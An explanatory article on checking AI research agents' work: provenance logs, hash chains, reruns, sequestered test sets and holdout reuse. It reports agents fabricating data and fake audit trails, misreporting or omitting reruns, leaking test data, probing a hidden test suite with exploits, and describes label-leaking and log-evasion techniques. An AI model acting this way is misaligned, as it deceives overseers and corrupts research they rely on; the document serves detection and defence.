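# Checking research done by AI agents: experiment records, reruns and independent replication

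## What a research agent hands over, and how it can mislead

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools for editing files, running commands and searching the web. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it chooses its own next action in at least one stage of the research.

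Some agents now handle every stage of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, cite an automated system, FARS, that finished 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, at an average cost of $1,040 each. Readers have to decide which of these papers to believe without having watched any of the work.

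### From question to write-up

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a simple research pipeline. One module generates an idea from two existing papers. Other modules turn the idea into testable hypotheses, each with a dataset, a baseline and a metric, and then into an implementation plan. A coding agent writes the programs and runs them. An evaluation module reviews the output, a revision module decides what to change after a failure, and a last module outlines the paper, which the coding agent then writes. The pipeline saves the idea note, hypotheses, plan, code, outputs, session logs and outline in a shared folder. Three of the four projects attempted failed. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper from the fourth.

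A run is one execution of a piece of code with fixed settings, data and random seed (the number that determines the chance elements). Between planning the research and writing the paper, an agent makes many runs, looks at the scores, and picks the ones to write up, a choice that few readers ever see.

Research agents vary in what they hand over. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, defines a submission as a paper, its code and its execution logs. A fuller package would add the data and the raw outputs, such as every label that a classifier predicted. But of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code and only 38% with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The instructions in *Into the Unknown* listed the required files and records, yet 128 of the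 135 submissions did not fully meet these requirements.

One example illustrates all the checks. An agent is asked to improve a text classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories. The existing version, the baseline, correctly labels 800 items in a 1,000-item test set (80%). The agent tries 40 variants and reports one of them, which correctly labels 827 (82.7%). The same organisation's agents produce 200 experiments that month, and 10 of them involve gaming, but nobody knows which 10. Gaming means getting a result that looks good in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, whether or not the agent intends it.

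### Three ways to repeat an experiment

There are three ways to repeat an experiment when its result is in doubt. A rerun executes the agent's code from a clean start on the same data. In a reimplementation, someone writes new code from the written description of the method, without seeing the original code. Fresh-task replication tests the same claim on data or tasks that the agent never had access to.

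| | Code | Data or tasks | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | the agent's own | the same | train the winning variant again from the supplied files and score it on the same 1,000 items |
| Reimplementation | new, from the description | the same | build the classifier from the paper alone and score it on the same 1,000 items |
| Fresh-task replication | the agent's own or new | new | score variant and baseline on messages that the agent has never seen |

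The literature has no settled names for the different ways of repeating a study. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, compared more than a dozen sets of definitions and found no common one. For example, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats rewriting the code and running it on the same data as a test of whether work is "robust". Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) count it as "replicability" in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, and Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) count it as "reproducibility" in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. So readers who are told that a result "replicated" learn little unless they also know what was kept the same.

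### How a result can mislead

Gaming takes several forms, and the order below runs roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

The crudest way an agent can mislead is to report a result from an experiment it never ran. In the example, the agent would never have trained the variant it credits with 82.7%. Yang, Liu and Xu built scenarios in which no honest agent could finish the task, including one with a sensor file that had nine column headings and no data. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature and a vibration level, and issued a maintenance schedule. All seven models in the study invented data when the file was empty, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Opening the source file is enough to expose the invention.

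More often, the number is in the agent's files but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions. They found 53 without proper support, and 47 of those were errors of this kind. One paper credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that came from the baseline. Another gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds. Searching the files for the digits would miss both errors, because both numbers are there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues decline to call any of the other six fabricated, since an agent can compute a value and fail to save it.

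The code may also do something other than what the paper describes. This was the most common integrity failure in *Into the Unknown*, affecting 90 of the 135 submissions. The mismatch is typically small, as when a paper gives 400 training epochs (passes through the data) and the logs record 320, or it gives ten seeds and the agent ran nine. In other cases, the agent changes the core of the method. One of Trehan and Chopra's agents was told to combine two published planning techniques, but it ran into time limits with 1% of the training done and rewrote the script around a simpler standard algorithm. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found papers that did not disclose testing on a subset of the data or on data the system had made up. In all these cases the reported results may match the outputs exactly, so an auditor (a person or model that judges a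 result from its records, code and outputs) has to compare the code with the text.

An AI judge produced the counts in *Into the Unknown*, and they depend on which model does the judging. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 submissions for integrity, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6.

Test answers can also leak into training. If some of the 1,000 test messages, or near copies of them, are in the training examples, the classifier has in effect been trained on the answers, and every rerun will repeat the inflated score. Lee and colleagues' judge flagged 23 submissions for using held-out data during development. Yang and colleagues saw no such behaviour in the 21 runs of their scenarios on test-set peeking, perhaps because a short task gives an agent far fewer chances to use the wrong file than a long open-ended project does.

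An agent can also mislead by reporting only the best of many runs, even when the code, the data and the number are all genuine. Suppose that none of the 40 variants is better than the baseline and that each has a true accuracy of 80%. On 1,000 items, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. A single variant would reach 82.7% about one time in fifty. But the best of 40 independent draws is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 80 + 2.16 × 1.26 is 82.7. The agent's reported score is therefore about what we would expect if none of the variants were an improvement. Variants of one classifier tend to get the same items right, which shrinks the effect somewhat. Readers can't correct for the selection if they don't know about the other 39 variants.

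*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two agents that were asked to invent a training technique. Both repeated near-identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look good. Anthropic's Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

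A task, metric or baseline chosen to flatter the results is even harder to detect. The agent might tune its own variants at length and the baseline hardly at all, or drop the most difficult categories from the test. Even if it discloses the choice, an auditor has to know what a fair comparison looks like in that field to object. Human researchers get this wrong too. Raff and colleagues describe a line of papers on metric learning in which network layers and optimisers were changed along with the component under test, which made the reported effects misleadingly large. In a cruder version, every model in a contest to train an image classifier quickly tried to change what the timing program measured, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a July 2026 post.

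Last, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when every number is right. Yang and colleagues gave agents retail data from a firm that set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so that sales drove advertising. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro noted the problem in a code comment, fitted an ordinary regression anyway, and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Agents also build later experiments on results they have misread. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts in the logs of earlier runs with the recorded results. Of the experiments that agents read as improvements, only 16% on a training-speed task and 29% on a chip-design task had beaten the best result so far. The agents built later experiments on 91% and 52% of them, respectively.

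### Why the checks leave intent aside

An honest error can leave the same records as deliberate manipulation. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that fine-tuned a model with a baseline score of 0.47 and then measured 0.52 on a 50-item test. The standard error of that test was 0.07, so the gain could easily be noise, and it vanished when the agent switched to the full 541 items. If the agent had stopped at 50 items, its files would have looked just like those of an agent that chose the small test because noise could produce an apparent gain.

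People who openly select the best of many runs leave the same kind of record as people fishing for a result. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports thousands of runs of small coding agents, in which three modified agents led their first screening. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed the confirmation test. Anyone who saw only the screening files would find many runs and one winner, the same pattern Owen and Bye found.

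An agent's own account of its work does little to show whether the result is sound. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), Claude declined to lead with its strongest finding because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". That reasoning is right, but the analysis still had to be corrected for about 30 looks. Owen and Bye could not tell whether their agents had cheated on purpose, become confused or behaved incoherently, and they excluded the inflated gains regardless. This seems the right rule, because forty tries inflate a score by the same amount whatever the agent's reason for making them.

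The causes of fabrication matter to whoever builds or instructs the agent. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to finish from their prompt, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2% of runs. The agents still invented missing data as often as before, but they disclosed doing so more often.

### Detection and false alarms

A check's detection rate is the share of gamed results it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound results it flags. Either rate is of little use without the other, because a check could detect every gamed result simply by flagging all results.

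Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that certifies a number only when it can trace that number to the right result. It passed 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers and 78 of the 158 sound ones. If every refusal counts as a flag, its detection rate is 87% and its false-alarm rate is 51%. A language model with the same evidence passed 19 of the unsupported numbers and about 95% of the sound ones, for a detection rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At these rates, among the month's 200 experiments, the program would flag about 9 of the 10 gamed ones and 96 of the 190 sound ones. The model would flag about 6 gamed and 10 sound experiments. These estimates are loose because the rates are for single numbers, not whole experiments, but they suggest that when gaming is uncommon, an auditor spends most of their time on false alarms. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accordingly treat a refusal as a reason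 for human review and never as evidence that a number is false.

### What each check compares

People use "the result" to mean several different things. Gundersen separates the outcome of an experiment (here, 1,000 predicted labels) from the analysis (82.7% correct) and the interpretation (the variant is better than the baseline). Several mismatches can occur between the labels and the interpretation, and each check compares one pair of things.

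| Comparison | Question in the example | Gaming that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with output | Do the saved outputs give 82.7% for this variant? | a number with no run behind it, or from a different run |
| Output with code | Does the supplied code, when it runs again, get 827 items right? | outputs that the code never produced |
| Code with description | Does the code train the classifier in the paper, on the data that the paper names? | simplified methods, test items in the training data |
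| Description with the world | Does the method beat the baseline on new messages? | the best of many runs, flattering tests, unsupported conclusions |

Passing one comparison doesn't show that the work would pass the others, and some gaming passes all four. The agent's 82.7% may be in the right log file, a rerun may return exactly 827, and the code may match the paper line by line, even though the variant is no better than the baseline. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that using the same code and data makes the same result more likely, but also reproduces any error or bias in either. Conversely, a variant could beat the baseline on new messages even though the 82.7% in the paper came from the wrong run, and an auditor who tested only on new messages would miss the error.

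## Recording the experiments so that the agent cannot alter the record

Most of these comparisons use files from the agent's own workspace. An auditor can match the reported 82.7% to the saved labels, and the labels to the code, but learns little if the agent could have edited all of them until they agreed. The remedy is to store a record of which code, data, settings and run produced each result (a provenance record) where the agent can't change it.

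### What a complete record holds

A complete record has an entry for every run the agent started, including those that crashed or that it abandoned. In the classifier example, the record has entries for all 40 variants, so that readers can take into account that the winner was selected from among them.

| Field | Entry for the winning run | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Run number and outcome | run 23 of 40, completed | count the attempts |
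| Code version | hash of the source files | read and rerun the code that actually ran |
| Data | hashes of the training and test files | confirm that the test set is the original one |
| Settings and seed | learning rate, training epochs, seed | repeat the run |
| Environment | software versions, type of processor | rebuild the conditions of the run |
| Raw outputs | all 1,000 predicted labels and all printed text | recompute the 82.7% |
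| Time and cost | start, end, processor time, price | compare the log with the bill |
| The agent's commands | every shell command, file edit and model call | see what happened between runs |

The time and cost fields can reveal missing entries. If each run takes 15 minutes on a rented graphics processor (GPU), 40 runs take ten hours. An auditor who finds only four runs in the log but ten hours on the bill knows that something is missing.

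Saving the plan for each run before the run starts also helps readers see whether a prediction came before the result. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a ledger that records each trial's proposal and the reasons for it first, then the code change, the scores, the final decision and, if the trial failed, the type of failure.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, a tool that records any run whose command starts with "kveritas run". One published record covers a language model's training run of 2 hours and 23 minutes. It contains the command, the seed, 7,200 readings of hardware use, and hashes of the code, data and printed output. It also gives the number of runs made under the tool, which a reader of the 82.7% would want to know. One run was started and kept, and none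 failed or were interrupted.

Few developers publish records this full. Of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, 20 had public code, but only nine had public seeds or execution traces. Some of those nine may have a seed but no log, since either was enough to be counted. The survey covers only what is public, and a developer may keep a record without releasing it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's own research assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 tasks. None of the 20 result folders from Anthropic's Claude Science contained a record of the software environment, although Anthropic's documentation describes one inside the application. All 20 folders from the team's own assistant had one, but Brueckner and colleagues ran the test themselves and work for the company that makes the assistant.

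### Freezing the code, data and software

Each entry has to identify the exact files that the run used by their content hashes, because an agent can save a new version of a script under the old file name. A content hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Keita and Homan treat the chance of a false match under SHA-256, the usual method, as practically zero.

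A snapshot is a frozen copy of code, data or a software environment, identified by its hash. For each run, the logging system can proceed as follows:

1. Copy and hash the source files, the settings and the data. If the data are too large to copy, hash them where they are.
2. Note the hash of the container image, a package that holds the programming language, the libraries and the system files that the code needs.
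3. Before the run begins, add a log entry with these hashes, the command and the time.
4. When the run ends, save and hash the raw outputs, and add another entry with the outcome, even if the run crashed.

The image's hash is safer than its name, because a developer can later attach the same name to a different image. An image doesn't include the GPU or its driver, so the log should list them separately. Leaving out the environment often makes a rerun impossible. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study by Samuel and Mietchen of published biomedical notebooks, which are documents that combine code and results. Of the 10,388 notebooks whose declared software could be installed, 1,203 ran without an error and 879 gave the original result. Missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

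A hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. The ledger in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* gives every code change and run an identifier computed from the trial's identifier, not from the file. These identifiers link the entries to one another, but they would stay the same if someone changed a file.

The log should be append-only, meaning the system accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. The logger corrects a mistake by adding another entry.

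### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain lets readers check that nobody has edited an append-only log. Each entry's hash covers the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Suppose the agent trains the winning variant with three seeds, and the resulting models get 827, 791 and 803 items right. The second score is below the baseline's 800, so someone later changes it to 821. Real hash chains use SHA-256, but simple arithmetic shows the principle. In this example, each hash is the last three digits of (17 × the previous hash) + the score, and the chain starts from 1.

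| Entry | Original score | Stored hash | Score after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 827 | 844 | 827 | 844 |
| 2 | 791 | 139 | 821 | 169 |
| 3 | 803 | 166 | 803 | 676 |

If the forger changes only the score, an auditor who recomputes the hash of entry two gets 169, but the log has 139. If the forger also replaces the 139 with 169, entry two passes, but the recomputed hash of entry three is now 676, and the log has 166. The forger then has to replace that hash too and, in a longer log, every hash after it.

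A forger who can rewrite the whole log can produce a chain that passes, but its final hash will be 676, and anyone who kept a copy of the original 166 will notice. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to storage outside the system, such as a public log or a store that does not allow changes. An outside copy also exposes the deletion of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. K-Veritas sends its final hash to a separate server, which signs it with a key that the researcher never holds. Each outside copy protects only the entries recorded before it, so it makes sense to send one after every run.

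### A valid chain can hold a false entry

A valid chain shows that nobody changed the entries after the logger wrote them, but the logger may still have recorded something false or left events out.

An agent's harness is the program that passes its commands to the computer and usually writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to test whether a hash chain over the log would reveal falsehoods written by the harness itself. They made one harness with such a chain leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

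A hash chain cannot reveal that an action was never logged, however strong the hashing. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove this briefly by comparing two histories that differ only in one action, which the logger omits. Both histories leave the same log, with the same valid signatures, so no check of that log can tell them apart. For example, a log of one run would fit both an agent that made one run and an agent that made 40 and recorded one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

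### Who writes the log

The most important design choice is who writes the log. If the execution environment writes it and the agent has no write access to it, the log is evidence of what the agent did that doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

Many research agents report on their own work. Trehan and Chopra told theirs to keep a session log of the work completed, the decisions made and the files changed. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps much fuller records. It commits its plans before the experiments, logs every model call with its response and cost, and keeps a list of file hashes. These logs are useful because an agent's reasons for a choice may appear nowhere else, but they can't establish whether a run took place, since they are the agent's own account.

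Agents have fabricated such evidence. Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 33 tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, for a total of 231 runs. The agents could run code, use a shell, edit files and quit with an explanation. Quitting with an explanation was the only correct response. Human annotators compared each report and execution trace with a checklist written in advance. They found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%), and either misconduct or seriously flawed work in 34.2%.

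In some of these runs, the agent also built what Yang and colleagues call a false audit trail, invented evidence that makes the result look genuine. Moonshot's Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It filled the gaps with invented details, such as a centrifuge speed of 4,000 rpm, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step. Alibaba's Qwen had no key for an online service that its task required, so it wrote a fake response from the service, with a message ID and usage figures, and analysed that. Claude generated its 2,400 rows of invented sensor data with a script that it had named and structured like ordinary data preparation.

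The study gives no separate rate for false audit trails. Misconduct occurred in 5 of the 21 runs with missing procedural steps, 7 of the 21 with forbidden or unavailable tools, and 7 of the 21 with missing data. When Yang and colleagues repeated the missing-data tasks, the agents invented data in 36 of 63 runs. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that every model invented data on all three tasks.

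A log from the environment would have helped in each case. A record of network traffic would contain no call to the service that Qwen claimed to have used. A record of file changes would show that Claude's source file had no rows and that a script created the 2,400 rows. The command log would show whether Kimi had run any literature search.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

To keep the agent from editing the log, the operator can run the logger under a different account or on another machine. The agent's network traffic should pass only through a relay that records it. Dai and colleagues set up 84 runs like this, and no outside connection bypassed the relay.

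Some systems protect the record only partially. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test system that hides its logger from the agent, which makes tampering less likely but is weaker than denying the agent access. Brueckner and colleagues' assistant builds its log by watching the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to it. But the log is in the project folder, and the agent's shell commands run with the researcher's permissions, so a command could presumably edit it. The log's method of labelling links between files and steps is worth copying. It marks each link as observed, inferred or merely declared by the model, and never upgrades a declared link.

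The harness can also leave gaps in the record. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several commands, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. They also audited 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

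To solve this, they kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. A program then compared the two logs, treating anything missing from the harness's log as an omission and anything found only there as an addition or a rewrite. With rules fixed before the 84 runs began, the program caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. It wrongly flagged no clean record for additions or rewrites, and the omissions it reported in 15 clean records were ones SWE-agent had really made. On an earlier set of runs, an AI reader given only the harness's log found 49% of the alterations and flagged 5% of the clean records.

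Recording both the model traffic and the processes also proved useful when a harness gave the model false results. Dai and colleagues had a harness change failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them, so the false results appeared in the traffic log too. The process log still contained the failed test's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

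The second log took up at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the format Dai and colleagues used. Most experiments use far more resources than this extra storage requires. Their tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may be different for research that lasts days.

### Systems in use and shared formats

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that worked on fourteen problems in six days for about $180 in model fees. The agent can't write to the kernel, the part of the system that holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data and the archive of results. The kernel itself records the agent's commands, and it scores each solution in a fresh environment instead of accepting the agent's report. Ganesan has deposited the quantum information, circuit routing and astronomy results on Zenodo, a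 public research archive, with their data and code. Outsiders can use these files to recheck a result, but they need the run log to count the attempts behind it.

The Infinity Machine's records have gaps. Some sessions ended abruptly and left their spending unrecorded, and one improved a quantum-channel result but ran out of memory before saving it. In another case the record was accurate but the scoring was wrong, because the agent that set up the task had entered the scoring range backwards. A solution that beat the previous best would have received a lower score than it. None of the system's checks caught the error, although it didn't affect the outcome.

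Good records also make errors easier to repair. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) saves every action its research agent takes and a snapshot of the code at each step that changes it. When a second agent examined these records, it found that the first had used test data while developing a model. The researchers found the round where this happened, returned to an earlier snapshot, closed the gap in the sandbox that had allowed it and repeated the affected work.

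*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026), designed for small research communities, keeps a permanent history of the analyses, data and arguments that agents publish. An agent corrects its work by publishing a new item that names the old one and gives the reason for the change. The old item stays, so readers can see what earlier work relied on. But the agents write the entries, and the software checks their form but not their content, so a fabricated result would also stay in the history.

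An ordinary log of an agent's commands can run to thousands of lines, which makes the discarded variants hard to find. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes organising the log around the things an agent produces, such as programs, tables and claims. Each gets an identifier and a hash, and append-only entries record where it came from, how it scored and whether the agent rejected it. An auditor could then list all 39 losing variants with one query. They could also trace a single number in a paper to the run that produced it.

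Yin and colleagues designed their log so that people can export it to existing standards. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the example, the 1,000 predicted labels are an entity, the training run that produced them is an activity, and the research agent is the agent responsible. RO-Crate packages research files with a machine-readable description. Different organisations can read one another's records in these formats, but using a standard format does not make the entries accurate.

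### What the log can miss

An agent with access to another computer can try 40 variants there and bring only the best one into the logged environment. K-Veritas counts failed and interrupted runs, but only those made through it, as Keita and Homan acknowledge. Brueckner and colleagues' log doesn't yet cover jobs on rented remote machines. Blocking unlogged network access helps, and so does comparing the log with computing bills.

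Runs can also go uncounted inside the logged environment. If one script trains all 40 variants in a loop and prints only the best score, a logger that counts commands will record one run. Brueckner and colleagues note that their log shows a command's effects on files but not what the command did internally. The running time may reveal the loop, and so may a count of how often the script read the test data.

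A program can also print a number that it never computed. K-Veritas ties the reported score to the program's printed output and compares the run with the hardware's activity, so training that used no processor time would be noticeable. The hardware comparison works poorly for short jobs. One published K-Veritas record covers a 1.8-second evaluation and is marked as having too few readings to judge. Keita and Homan also note that someone who controls the operating system can feed the tool false readings.

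Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same result. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which produces small differences that can grow during training. Companies also update the models they host, sometimes without changing the name. The test system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* therefore logs both the model name it requested and the name the provider returned. Saving the models' outputs is safer. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* stores every model response, and one command regenerates the paper's numbers from its records without calling a model.

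If the data are private, the log can record their hash instead of their contents. The K-Veritas record of the 143-minute training run does this for 50 data files, so anyone who later gets access to the files can confirm that they haven't changed. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the test items were also in the training data. Hashing a single short value gives little privacy, because an outsider can hash every possible value and look for a match.

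The log may contain personal data that the organisation later has to delete. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and computes the chain from a hash of them. The operator can then erase the contents and keep the entry, and the chain will still pass verification.

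## Holding back test data and preparing fresh tasks

A complete log would show that the reported 82.7% was the best of 40 scores, but not whether the winning variant is better than the baseline. To find out, an auditor has to score the variant on messages that weren't used to choose it. These usually come from a sequestered test set, which is test data that the research agent can't access and that someone else scores.

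The organisation has to set this data aside before the agent starts. Once the agent has read the test messages, or has picked a variant by its score on them, the organisation has to collect and label new ones. At 30 seconds per message, labelling 1,000 takes one person a little over eight hours. Choosing the test in advance also makes it harder for the auditor to pick one that favours the verdict they expect.

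### Setting up a sequestered test set

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a working version. Their research agent enters past contests from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Before it starts, the surrounding system splits the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the winner afterwards. A similar arrangement for the text classifier takes seven steps:

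1. Split the labelled messages at random into a training set, a search set and a final set, and record a hash of each.
2. Store the search and final sets on a system where the agent has no account. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, note that Kaggle gives competitors the test items and withholds only the labels. An agent could label the items itself, so it is safer to withhold both.
3. Accept only frozen submissions, which consist of the code and the trained model with a hash of each.
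4. Score each submission on the separate system, in a clean container with no network access, so that the submitted code can't send the test messages out.
5. Return only a rounded score, or only whether the submission beat the best so far.
6. Limit the number of submissions, counting those from all copies of the agent together.
7. When the search is over, score one chosen submission and the baseline on the final set, once.

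The last step matters because choosing among many candidates on the final set would inflate the winner's score again. AIRA2 uses its last 10% of the data to choose a winner, so its published results come from a fourth set, the contest's own test data, which neither the agent nor the search program has access to.

Copies of an agent can also pass information to one another. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) found that agents read the work of parallel runs through a shared code repository and left notes for "future runs" in persistent memory. The scoring system also needs protection. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models before release, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

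Agents behave very differently when the data is withheld. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested Claude-based agents that developed models on eight datasets. When the agents saw only their validation scores, those scores stayed close to the results on data the agents never queried. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

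The arrangement also helps the research itself. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared AIRA2 with a version in which agents made their own data splits and reported their own scores. They credit the hidden, fixed evaluation with a gain of 13.0 points in percentile rank against human competitors after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, even though it left agents with a fifth less training data. Without the hidden evaluation, the search kept selecting candidates that scored well because of a lucky split, and it stopped improving.

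### How much the best of 40 variants gains by chance

Suppose that every variant has the same true accuracy p and that the test has n items. Each variant's score is then roughly p + s × Z, where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and s is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). The best of k scores is p plus s times the largest of k such draws. The expected inflation is therefore

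inflation = s × m(k),

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws. To find m(k), note that the chance of all k draws falling below a value z is Φ(z)^k, where Φ(z) is the chance that one draw does. The average of the distribution with that formula is m(k). With p at 80%, as in the example, the inflation is:

| Variants tried | m(k) | Inflation on 1,000 items | Inflation on 10,000 items |
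|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |

If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the formula is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because luck that all variants share doesn't affect which one scores highest. With a correlation of 0.75, the inflation from 40 variants on 1,000 items halves from 2.7 to about 1.4 points. For variants of one classifier, 2.7 points is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

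A rerun on the same messages gives the inflated 827 again. On 1,000 fresh messages, the variant would get about 800 right.

The fresh score is subject to chance, so the auditor should run the baseline on the same messages. Only messages that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If 100 of 1,000 messages are of this kind, the standard error of the difference is √100/1,000, or one percentage point. Suppose the auditor confirms the result when the fresh gain is at least 1.35 points, half the reported gain. A variant with no real gain would pass about 9% of the time, and a variant with a real gain of 2.7 points would fail about as often. With 4,000 fresh messages, both error rates would fall below 1%.

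Some shrinkage on fresh data is normal even when a variant is really better, because the variant that scored highest has usually had some luck. A gain that falls from 2.7 points to 1.5 is still a gain. Fresh messages can't correct an unfair comparison, because a baseline that the agent hardly tuned will do badly on them too.

### How repeated scoring leaks a hidden set

An agent that can submit predictions many times can work out the hidden labels from the scores. Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages, each in one of two categories, and the scorer returns the exact number correct. If the agent changes one prediction between two submissions, the count rises or falls by one, which reveals that message's label. Repeating this for every message reveals all the labels in about 1,000 submissions.

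Blum and Hardt describe a faster attack. The attacker submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. The vote combines the kept lists' slight advantages over chance. The resulting bias grows in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden labels. With 400 random lists and 1,000 labels, the combined guess would score about 64% on the hidden set and 50% on any other data.

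The reusable holdout limits this leak by giving the analyst as little information as possible about sound results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm, Thresholdout, that compares a result's average on the training data with its average on the hidden data. The analyst gets only a confirmation if the two are close, and a value with calibrated random noise added if they are far apart.

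The guarantee holds no matter how the analyst uses earlier answers to choose each question, as long as the data are independent draws from one source. For n hidden items, the algorithm can answer a number of questions exponential in n if the analyst overfits at most on the order of n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on overfitting as a weakness and proposes a method that can test a broader class of hypotheses. Classifiers that label nearly all their training messages correctly will always score far higher on training data than on hidden data, so every question would count as overfitting. Comparing hidden scores with scores on a separate visible set avoids this.

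Blum and Hardt designed their remedy, the Ladder, for leaderboards. The scorer stores the best score so far and releases a new one only if a submission beats it by a set margin. Otherwise it returns the old best. If the best score is 80% and the margin is one point, a submission that scores 80.6% gets back 80%, and one that scores 81.4% gets back 81%, rounded to the nearest point. The agent never sees small chance differences, so it can't build on them.

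The Ladder guarantees that the leading score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With k submissions and n test items, the error is at most on the order of ((log k)/n)^(1/3). The guarantee doesn't cover the other submissions. Going from 40 submissions to 4,000 raises the error bound by about a third, whereas the bias from the voting attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold. But for 40 submissions and 1,000 items, the expression comes to about 15 points before multiplying by an unspecified constant, which is far too loose to confirm a gain of 2.7 points.

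The margin can also adjust to the variation between submissions. Blum and Hardt applied such a version to 1,785 real submissions from 200 Kaggle teams, and the rankings barely changed. Using several accounts weakens the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A submission limit therefore has to cover all copies of an agent.

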